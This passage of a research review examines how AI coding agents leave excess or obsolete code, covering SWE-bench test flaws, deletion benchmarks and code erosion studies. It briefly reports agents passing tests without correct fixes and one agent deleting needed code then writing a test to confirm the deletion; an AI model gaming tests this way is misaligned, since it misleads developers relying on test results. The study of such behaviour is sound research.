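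Withholding the tests did not solve the problem. Agents without access to them built real libraries, but their versions failed between 33 and 74 tests. These agents relied on their own unit tests, which did not exercise the table as a user would.

The experiment covers one task and two agents, so it shows that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is. The two conditions with access also differed in several instructions, so the warning alone may not explain the difference between them. Agents on SWE-bench Verified cannot run the tests that decide the result. The closest everyday parallel to the experiment is a developer who tells an agent to keep working until a given set of tests passes.

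### Tests that reject valid patches

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. This rate does not describe the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model struggled with, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

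OpenAI also found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for functionality that the description never mentioned. One came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three problems in the same function, and the tests covered all three, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

Tests like these reward code that goes beyond the task description. In one Django task, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request, so a patch that does only what the issue describes will fail. Training on many such tasks could teach an agent to build more than the issue describes, though OpenAI did not study this effect.

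METR's finding that the tests wrongly rejected a patch on only one of 27 issues does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR counted valid patches that the tests actually rejected, on issues it had not picked for being hard. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid patch, and some patches will pass such tests by luck or because the model recalls the original fix.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found that some tests were too strict and others too lenient. An automated review, with a final check by a researcher, marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. Many of these tasks had overly strict tests or missing requirements. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The automated review put this figure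 at 4.1%.

The same errors occur in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and identified 484 incorrect patches that passed the tests. The study built 493 extra tests, which caught 264 of these patches. It also found three tasks where a test required the old behaviour that the patch was supposed to change.

Repairing all these tests would make the scores better measures of correctness, but it would not make them sensitive to excess code.

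### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from the second half of 2026. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks that build maintainers' standards into the grading.

For FrontierCode, Cognition had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write the conditions that a patch must meet. A patch scores zero if it fails any condition that would stop a maintainer from merging it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). These conditions can limit the number of changed lines or how much the code grows overall, so the benchmark can penalise excess code directly.

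It can also reject code that behaves correctly for other reasons. One task required a function that prints every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer's conditions rule this solution out for that reason.

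Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of tasks. These scores combine correctness, design and quality, and are not merge rates. The maintainers set the rules in advance instead of judging each patch, and a language model grades some of the criteria. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools.

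Models scored higher on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which graded them on 100 tasks written by software engineers, using conditions based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The benchmark awards partial credit and uses different tasks, so the higher scores don't show that these models write more acceptable code than FrontierCode suggests.

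Accounts from working maintainers are mixed. De Icaza writes that over the past year, AI fixes for his terminal library have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, is less positive about AI-written code for Apache DataFusion, a database project. He still sees a lot that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. A patch for a problem nobody has is unnecessary, even if it passes every test.

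In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. Most mainly added code, and projects rarely merged them. But ordinary contributions often add code too, and the sample contains only flagged pull requests, so we would need a comparison with accepted patches to tell whether the additions were part of the problem.

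## Do models delete what developers delete?

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether passing patches contain excess code. It uses the term "deletion avoidance" for the tendency to keep code that the intended edit requires removing. To look for this tendency, the researchers first compared patches that models had already submitted to SWE-bench Verified with the merged human patches. They then wrote stricter checks for some of the tasks, built a benchmark that requires only deletion, and tried to train models out of deletion avoidance.

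About three-quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (377 of 500) require at least one deletion outside the test files. Many of these deletions are corrections. A diff, the line-by-line record of a patch, lists a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so fixing a faulty condition counts as deleting the old one. The Astropy patch, by contrast, removed seven lines without replacing them.

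### Deletion recall and precision

Suppose a developer removes four lines. A model removes three of those lines and two others.

```
deletion recall     = 3 of the developer's 4 deletions = 75%
deletion precision  = 3 of the model's 5 deletions     = 60%
```

Ebrahimi and colleagues count a match only when the model's patch and the developer's patch delete the same line at the same place in the original file. Low recall means the model kept code the developer removed, while low precision means it removed code the developer kept.

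The comparison covers five models' patches from the benchmark's public leaderboard, submitted between July and November 2025. Every submission used OpenHands, an open-source program that runs a model as a coding agent, so differences between agent programs could not affect the results. Among the tasks that involve deletion, all five models solved 197 and all five failed 57.

| Model | Recall, solved by all | Precision, solved by all | Recall, failed by all | Precision, failed by all |
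|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% |

Even on tasks that every model solved, the best average recall was 71.7%. The low recall on failed tasks is less informative, because a patch that misunderstands the issue usually changes the wrong lines.

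On the solved tasks, median recall was 100% for all five models, so each model removed everything the developer did on at least half of those tasks. The averages are lower because the models left most of the code in place on a minority of tasks. Going by the spread the paper reports, Claude Opus 4.5 removed at most 39% of what the developer deleted in its worst quarter of tasks, and Kimi K2 at most 20%.

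Models seem to miss a larger share of the required deletions in tasks that have many of them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues pooled all the required deletions in the solved tasks, models edited the right file for over 92% of them but deleted the exact line for under 52%. The line-level figure is lower than the average recall, probably because pooling gives more weight to tasks with many deletions.

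The precision figures don't fully fit the idea that models are reluctant to delete. A model that avoided deleting would make few deletions, most of which the developer also made, so its precision should be well above its recall. But GPT-5's precision and recall are nearly equal, and SAGE's precision is slightly lower than its recall. Between a quarter and a third of what the models deleted on solved tasks was code that the developer kept. This mismatch looks at least partly like two programmers solving the same problem in different ways.

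The benchmark has only one human patch for each issue, so we can't tell how much of the difference is ordinary variation between developers. Developers might match each other's deletions 95% of the time, or 75%. The difference may also be larger on new issues, because OpenAI found that models had seen solutions to some of these tasks during training, which could make their patches more like the developers'.

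### Old code behind a new condition

Ebrahimi and colleagues next used an AI classifier to work out what models did instead of deleting. In 29.0% of passing patches, the model kept code that the developer had removed and added a condition or fallback to steer the program around it. They named this pattern "Guard-and-Go".

A patch described by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, has the same form. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, it also refused points with ordinary coordinates, because the function that extracts the imaginary part, `im`, then always returned a value that Python treats as true. Both versions below are slightly simplified. The developer corrected the condition:

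```python
if any(im(x).is_zero is False for x in coords):
    raise ValueError('Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.')
```

An agent called CodeStory kept the faulty condition and put another one around it:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(im(x) for x in coords):
        raise ValueError('Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.')
```

The agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests. It stops the false alarm by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate. Wang and colleagues exposed the fault with a test that creates such a point.

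The example also shows a weakness of line matching. The agent indented the old check further, so a plain diff lists those lines as deleted and then added again. Unless a comparison ignores indentation, it can count logic as deleted when it is still there.

These guards vary in how much needless code they leave. Ebrahimi and colleagues sorted 550 of the patches, including some that had failed the tests, into ten types. In the most common type (40.2% of the patches), the guard handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input. Another 17.3% add a branch for one category of input, and 10.9% check whether something is missing and return a default value. Only ten of the 550 patches have a guard that makes the old code unreachable, so that a developer could delete it without changing the program's behaviour. In most of the others, the old code is still needed, and removing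 it would mean writing a replacement.

Patches that add a guard are not always longer than the developer's. Among 494 passing patches with a guard, 61% changed more lines than the developer patch, 10% the same number and 29% fewer. GLM-4.6's patches were larger in 98% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5's were larger in 33% and smaller in 45%. A guard can be the quickest way to make a test pass, but someone later has to understand both the new condition and the faulty code inside it.

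The 29.0% figure depends on the classifier. To reduce errors, the classifier had to quote both the retained code and the new guard, and the researchers discarded cases where they could not find both quotations. One author checked 50 of the sorted patches and agreed that the quoted lines fitted the assigned type. This check did not test the overall rate or whether each guard was bad code. An error of a few percentage points in either direction would be unsurprising. The recall figures come from comparing line positions, so they do not depend on the classifier.

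### A different patch may be just as good

The developer's patch is only one valid repair. Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that would pass with the developer's patch and fail with an agent's, or the reverse, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches from three agents behaved differently from the developer's. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Many patches therefore differ from the developer's without being demonstrably wrong, so a missing deletion should not automatically count as an error.

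In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided the problem by creating the bugs themselves. They put one or two small errors into each of 400 short, working Python functions. Undoing those errors changes at most two lines and requires no judgement about what a developer would prefer.

Models often changed far more code than the fix required. One function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Its version and the one-line correction pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs from five leading models, all with especially heavy rewriting, and found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks.

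A person audited 100 of the heavy rewrites. Of the cases with a clear verdict, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess changes by about a third and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Most of the extra code was therefore not helping the models pass.

This supports the finding about guards more than the one about missed deletions, because Zhu and colleagues measured how much models rewrote around a small fault. Short functions also omit facts about the rest of a project that could make a guard worthwhile, and Luo and colleagues showed that a single such fact can decide whether it is.

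### Checks for leftover code

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to know how many passing patches would fail if the tests required the deletion. They started with 69 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's changed lines, and analysed 65 of them. They used a scoring rule to pick the most important removal in each task, favouring conditions and whole blocks of code over minor tidying. Two tasks had no meaningful removal. Existing tests covered the removal in 24 of the other 63 tasks, leaving 39 where it was untested.

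For each of those 39, they wrote a check that reads the source file, without running the program, and fails if the targeted lines are still there. They kept the 34 checks that reliably distinguished the original code from the developer's version.

Four leading models solved 63.2% of the 34 tasks under the original tests and 41.9% with the new checks. With four attempts at each task, this works out to 86 passing patches under the original tests and 57 with the new checks. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests still contained the code that the developer removed.

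The lower figure is not a corrected success rate, because a model that repairs the behaviour another way fails a check for particular lines. OpenAI's audit treated tests that enforce such implementation details as flawed. The researchers also chose tasks with heavy deletion and dropped those where existing tests already covered the deletions, which favours a large effect. A fall of 21.3 points on 34 tasks would lower a score on the full 500 by about 1.4 points.

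A narrower finding still holds despite these objections. On tasks where removing code is a large part of the fix, passing patches often leave the targeted code in place, and this does not lower their ordinary score.

### When deletion is the whole task

Real repairs both delete and add code, so a model may leave old lines in place because it chose a different replacement. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks that require only deletion.

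The tasks come from the version histories of popular Python and JavaScript projects. The team collected changes that removed lines from a file without adding any, then ranked about 74,000 of them by file length, lines deleted and number of separate places affected. The benchmark consists of the 200 highest-ranked changes. In a typical task, an eight-word request calls for deleting 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requests, and an author checked that each covered the whole deletion.

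A program scores the result without running the code or using another model to judge it. The model succeeds if it removes all the targeted code and everything else still works as written in the developer's version. Commenting the code out or disabling it does not count as removal.

Success rates ranged from 18.0% for Qwen3-30B to 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 74.0%, and the best open-weight models reached 65% to 67%. There were nine tasks that all twelve models solved and 19 that none of them solved.

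These rates come from unusually hard deletions, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would fail to remove one unused function. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had an advantage because it wrote the requests. But alternative repairs no longer explain the failures, because the task specifies which code to remove and the model has the whole file.

### Deleting too much

In 69.8% of CanItDelete failures across all twelve models, the model left some of the targeted code in place. In nearly all the rest, it removed all the targeted code but also other code, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call over-deletion.

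They describe adding code while keeping the target as the dominant failure and see it as another case of the guard pattern, but their breakdown doesn't show that it dominates. When each model is weighted by its number of failures, this type accounts for about 25% of the total, deleting only part of the target for another 25%, and over-deletion for about 27%.

Over-deletion matters most for some of the stronger models, causing 56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 48% of GLM-5.2's. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of tasks with leftover code fell from 114 to 20, while the number in which the model removed the target but made an invalid edit rose from 14 to 32. The newer model is much better overall, and most of its failures no longer come from leaving code behind. Nearly two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.8's failures still do.

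The researchers then gave five models progressively more help. One prompt forbade guards, fallbacks and other workarounds. The next also named the functions or regions involved, and the last listed the exact lines to delete. (Technical failures left Claude Opus 4.8 with 173 usable tasks, which is why its starting score differs slightly from the one above.)

| Model | Original request | Workarounds forbidden | Regions named | Exact lines given | Target removed but edit invalid, exact lines given |
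|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% | 26.0% |

Forbidding workarounds changed success by at most 2.5 points in either direction. If models had understood the task but preferred to add a guard, this instruction should have helped more. Naming the regions helped GLM-5.2 by seven points and the other models less. Only giving them the exact lines produced large gains, so the models' main difficulty was finding all the code to delete and knowing where to stop.

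Giving the models the exact lines to delete nearly eliminated leftover code for every model except Qwen3-235B, which still left some in 17.5% of tasks. It did not reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of invalid edits after removing the target, which was 16.0% of tasks with the original request and 16.5% with the exact lines. Both models had been told to preserve all the other text.

Models can do narrower deletion jobs well with the right support. The food-delivery company DoorDash uses agents to clean up old feature flags, switches that turn part of a program on or off. Once a feature is permanent, its flag and the code for the unused setting can be deleted. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports usable pull requests for 45 of 50 flags, at an average cost of $4.79 each. The agents could look up each flag's live setting, a person checked the plan, and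 automated checks had to pass. This system gave the agents much of the information about what to delete that models lacked on CanItDelete, though the jobs were also more uniform.

### Cleaning up a whole project

CanItDelete gives a model one file and instructions on what to remove. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find obsolete code scattered through a project. They took code that 34 Python projects had deleted in the past and put it back into the current versions, keeping only cases where it broke at least one working test. Undoing the insertion is therefore always a valid solution, and on average it means deleting 257 lines from 16 files.

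The agents were told that old code had returned and were asked to remove it. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven models, deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average but passed all the hidden tests in only 23.0% of the 200 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came close, at 21.5%, and the weakest model managed 1.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 often reached the one-hour limit, which explains part of their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra submitted its work in every failed run, so the limit doesn't explain its failures.

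The agents generally did delete code. Of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs, only 2.1% deleted nothing, while 12.4% removed at least 90% of the obsolete lines. In 115 runs, the agent broke tests that had been passing. Kimi K3, for example, deleted a method that the current version of one project still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone, and the test passed.

On 40 of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instructions with a request to find out why the project was not working and fix it.

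| Model | Obsolete lines deleted, cleanup requested | Obsolete lines deleted, repair requested | Tasks solved, cleanup requested | Tasks solved, repair requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved six of the 40 tasks under each instruction, even though it deleted only about half as much obsolete code when asked for a repair. A score based only on tests would have shown no difference. The number of solved tasks halved for the other two models, but the drops were only four tasks and two tasks, too few to tell much.

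The comparison does not separate a preference for keeping code from the effect of the instructions. The repair request did not mention that old code had returned, and it included an instruction to avoid unrelated edits. A developer with the same instructions would probably delete less too. The request does resemble everyday use, in which someone reports a fault without mentioning cleanup. The result suggests that current agents leave much of the obsolete code behind unless someone asks them to look for it.

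### Reluctance to delete, or eagerness to edit

The same model can leave old code in place on one task and delete too much on another, which a simple dislike of deletion does not easily explain. Models may instead be inclined to make some visible change whether or not the task needs one. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, using 200 SWE-bench Verified issues. They applied the developer's fix first, then gave agents the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing except, at most, tests and documentation.

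Agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Instructions had a strong effect. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when given only the issue, in 47.5% when told to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and in 88.5% when also told that it could stop if the bug was already gone. This last prompt also made models more likely to do nothing when an earlier patch was wrong and the bug remained.

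Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias. They suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change, but they did not train models to test this. The bias is a plausible explanation for over-deletion, because a model that has removed the right lines may keep editing. It does not by itself explain why models so often add a guard. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the bias combines with a preference for adding, which psychologists have also found in people.

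The evidence that models generally avoid deleting code is therefore weaker than the name "deletion avoidance" implies. The evidence is stronger for two narrower findings, that patches that pass the tests often keep code the developer removed and that models have trouble finding everything a large deletion should include. The objection about alternative repairs weakens the recall figures but not the results on CanItDelete or RepoClean, where the tasks require specific code to be deleted.

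### Training a model to delete

If models delete badly because they see few examples of deletion in training, adding more should help. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that their company had developed. They trained one version on an ordinary collection of coding data and another on the same collection plus 12,821 deletion examples, which made up about 0.7% of the training text.

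| Measure | Ordinary training | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete, success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete, targeted code left behind | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete, over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

The model's success on deletion tasks doubled but remained low, rising from 13 to about 27 of 200 tasks. The share of attempts that left targeted code behind fell by 13.9 percentage points. Roughly half of that drop was offset by more correct edits, and most of the rest by more attempts that deleted too much.

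The 5.3-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is more surprising, because that benchmark mostly asks for bug fixes. Scores on CanItEdit and EditBench, which test user-requested edits, barely changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that most SWE-bench Verified tasks involve some deletion, so better deletion could produce this pattern.

The kind of training data could also explain this result. Of the added examples, 2,821 came from a larger model working as an agent on whole projects, and tests confirmed each result. Those examples may have taught the small model how to search a project and complete a repair, skills that help on SWE-bench Verified regardless of the kind of edit. Training a third version of the model on the same number of agent examples, without a focus on deletion, would distinguish between the two explanations.

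The researchers ran each benchmark three times but trained each version only once, and published no measure of variation. They describe the result as a signal, not a solution. It shows that a small amount of data can change how often a weak model leaves code behind. They did not test whether the same addition would help a model like Claude Opus 4.8, which already succeeds on most of these tasks.

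## How excess code builds up over repeated changes

A few needless lines in one patch do little harm, but whoever changes the program next has to build on them. SWE-bench Verified cannot measure how such lines accumulate, because each task starts from code that human developers wrote and maintained. Researchers have studied the build-up by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs and by tracking real projects after developers began using AI.

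### Agents that must extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight stages called checkpoints. The problems have 196 checkpoints in total.

In one problem, the agent first builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version must later rewrite that logic or work around it.

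The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint it receives the new requirements and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The requirements describe only what the program should accept and produce, so the agent chooses the files, functions and overall design. Tests check the program's behaviour, but the agent never sees them or their results.

No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 14.8% of the checkpoints. This standard is harsh because tests from earlier checkpoints carry forward, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the carried-over tests, it passed 28.1%.

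### Measuring verbosity and erosion

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. A line that does both counts once.

```
verbosity = flagged or duplicated lines / all lines
```

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The calculation gives each function a "mass", which depends mainly on its cyclomatic complexity and less on its length:

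```
mass    = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines in the function)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Take an invented 80-line program with ten lines of imports and constants and three functions:

| Function | Lines | Complexity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | 36 | 12 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| `load` | 25 | 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| `report` | 9 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

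Only `parse` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/96, or 0.75. If 12 lines match a wasteful pattern, 16 are duplicates, and 4 fall into both groups, verbosity is (12 + 16 − 4)/80, or 0.30.

Suppose `parse` had 25 lines and a complexity of 9 before the latest change, and erosion was 0. The agent then added three branches for a new file format, which took the function over the threshold. If it had put those branches in a separate function, erosion would have stayed at 0 and the same tests would have passed. Erosion can also jump sharply in a small program, because one extra branch can move a function's entire mass over the threshold.

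Verbosity counts some code that can be shortened but not deleted, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that a developer could delete 30% of the program. *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists a pattern that flags `a < b and b < c` because Python also accepts `a < b < c`. Fixing that shortens a line without removing it. Some patterns are also matters of taste. One of the researchers' examples of verbose code filters a list in a way that many Python programmers prefer.

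### Most programs got worse

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%, where a trajectory is one model's path through one problem. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function went from 27.5 to 69.0. Erosion is a proportion, so it would have stayed level as the programs grew if the agents had spread new logic across functions as evenly as before.

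Claude Opus 4.7's work on a resource-management tool shows how this happens. Its `main` function reads the user's command and decides which part of the program to run. At the first checkpoint, the function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it left the reading of options to a standard Python library. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which contains a pair of branches like this for each of seven options (simplified here):

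```python
if tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

One short helper function could have handled all seven. The agent never wrote one.

Such repetition accounts for most of the rise in verbosity. Duplicated structure grew by 96% over the course of the problems, while the density of lines matching the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents wrote individual lines in much the same style throughout, but increasingly repeated existing code. A reviewer who reads only the latest patch could easily miss this, because the earlier copy often lies outside the changed lines.

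The average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.2-fold, and the share of checkpoints passing their core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The evidence that worsening code caused these changes is weak. Erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate, which is practically zero, and 0.167 with its cost. Line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. But longer programs usually do more, so even those figures may reflect harder requirements rather than excess code.

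### Comparison with 473 human projects

Code in human projects also gets worse over time. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects to see how agents compare. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each project's history.

| Measure | Human projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
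| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

Popularity made little difference to the figures for human-written code. Average erosion was 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000.

Agents' programs were about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the human projects. The rates of decline are harder to compare, because each step for an agent is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while for a human project it is the gap between two sampled commits. Most of the human projects are also older and larger than the agents' programs, so a single change has less effect on a project-wide average. Over two-thirds of the human projects also became more verbose, so the difference in how often verbosity rises is modest.

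The verbosity comparison may also be biased against the agents. The researchers drew some of their patterns from wasteful code they had seen agents write, but did not build a matching set from human code. Erosion doesn't have this problem, but it may depend on the kind of program, since command-line tools tend to have one function that processes the user's options and many libraries don't need one. Deliberate design choices can also raise the scores. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models. The study did not have human programmers work through the same 36 problems, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

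Among 321 projects in the human histories with enough commits before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common, the median project's verbosity rose by 0.002 and its erosion by 0.014. The rise in erosion is about half of what an agent's program typically gained at one checkpoint. AI may have contributed to these increases, but projects also change as they age.

### Stronger models are not always more verbose

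Results vary widely between models, which the agents' averages don't show. The table gives the share of checkpoints at which each model passed every test, the share at which it passed the core tests, and its two quality scores (lower is better).

| Model | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
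| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.5 fully passed the most checkpoints and had the lowest scores for both erosion and verbosity, so passing more tests does not require more bloated code. OpenAI's models improved on both quality measures with each release. Anthropic's worsened slightly, even though Opus 4.7 passed the core tests more often than Opus 4.5.

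The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex program and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, but this probably accounts for little of the difference. Kimi K2.5 ran in three different agent programs, and its erosion was 0.71 or 0.72 in each.

The verbosity gap is less reliable because it depends on the list of patterns used. With Snorkel AI's longer list of 341 patterns, GPT-5.5 scores 0.27 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.30, so the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03, while the erosion gap stays at about 0.2. The leaderboard includes no model newer than GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether either company's trend continued with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

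### Asking for better code

If agents write bloated code because nobody has asked them not to, a better prompt should help. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench asks only for a program that fully meets the requirements. Orlanski and colleagues tried two others on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt warns against unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers, variables used only once, long chains of conditions and very large functions. The "plan-first" prompt includes most of the same warnings and tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

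| Model | Prompt | All tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
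| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered verbosity by about a third and erosion by 34% to 58%. With it, GPT-5.5's average verbosity was close to the human average, and its average erosion was below the human average. Part of the drop in verbosity may have occurred because the prompt names things the measure counts, such as single-use variables.

The programs started out cleaner but kept getting worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

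The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages the agent from tidying older code. The plan-first prompt has no such restriction and includes a request to refactor every time, yet quality declined with that prompt too. Neither prompt contains an instruction to look for duplication left over from earlier checkpoints, and adding one might work better. In the RepoClean experiment, agents deleted far more obsolete code when their instructions mentioned cleanup than when the instructions covered only a repair. A fairer test of prompting would give the agent a separate cleanup turn after each checkpoint.

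Cleaner code came with lower scores for correctness. The share of checkpoints fully passed fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first, and the average cost per checkpoint rose by 12%. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 29 fully passed checkpoints to 18 under the anti-slop prompt. If the loss is real, it fits the argument that defensive code protects against failures on hidden tests, because the prompt discourages some of that code. But each combination has only one reported run, and one early mistake can cause several checkpoints in a row to fail. GPT-5.3 Codex's score did not fall under the anti-slop prompt, and the much weaker MiniMax M2.7 went from four checkpoints to five. On the core tests, the average pass rate fell by 2.9 points with the anti-slop prompt but rose by 0.8 with plan-first.

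### GitClear's record of code changes

In everyday programming, unlike in SlopCodeBench, people usually decide what to build and can clean up after an agent. GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, tracks what ends up in real projects. Its 2026 report with the software company GitKraken covers 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. About a quarter of the commits involved AI.

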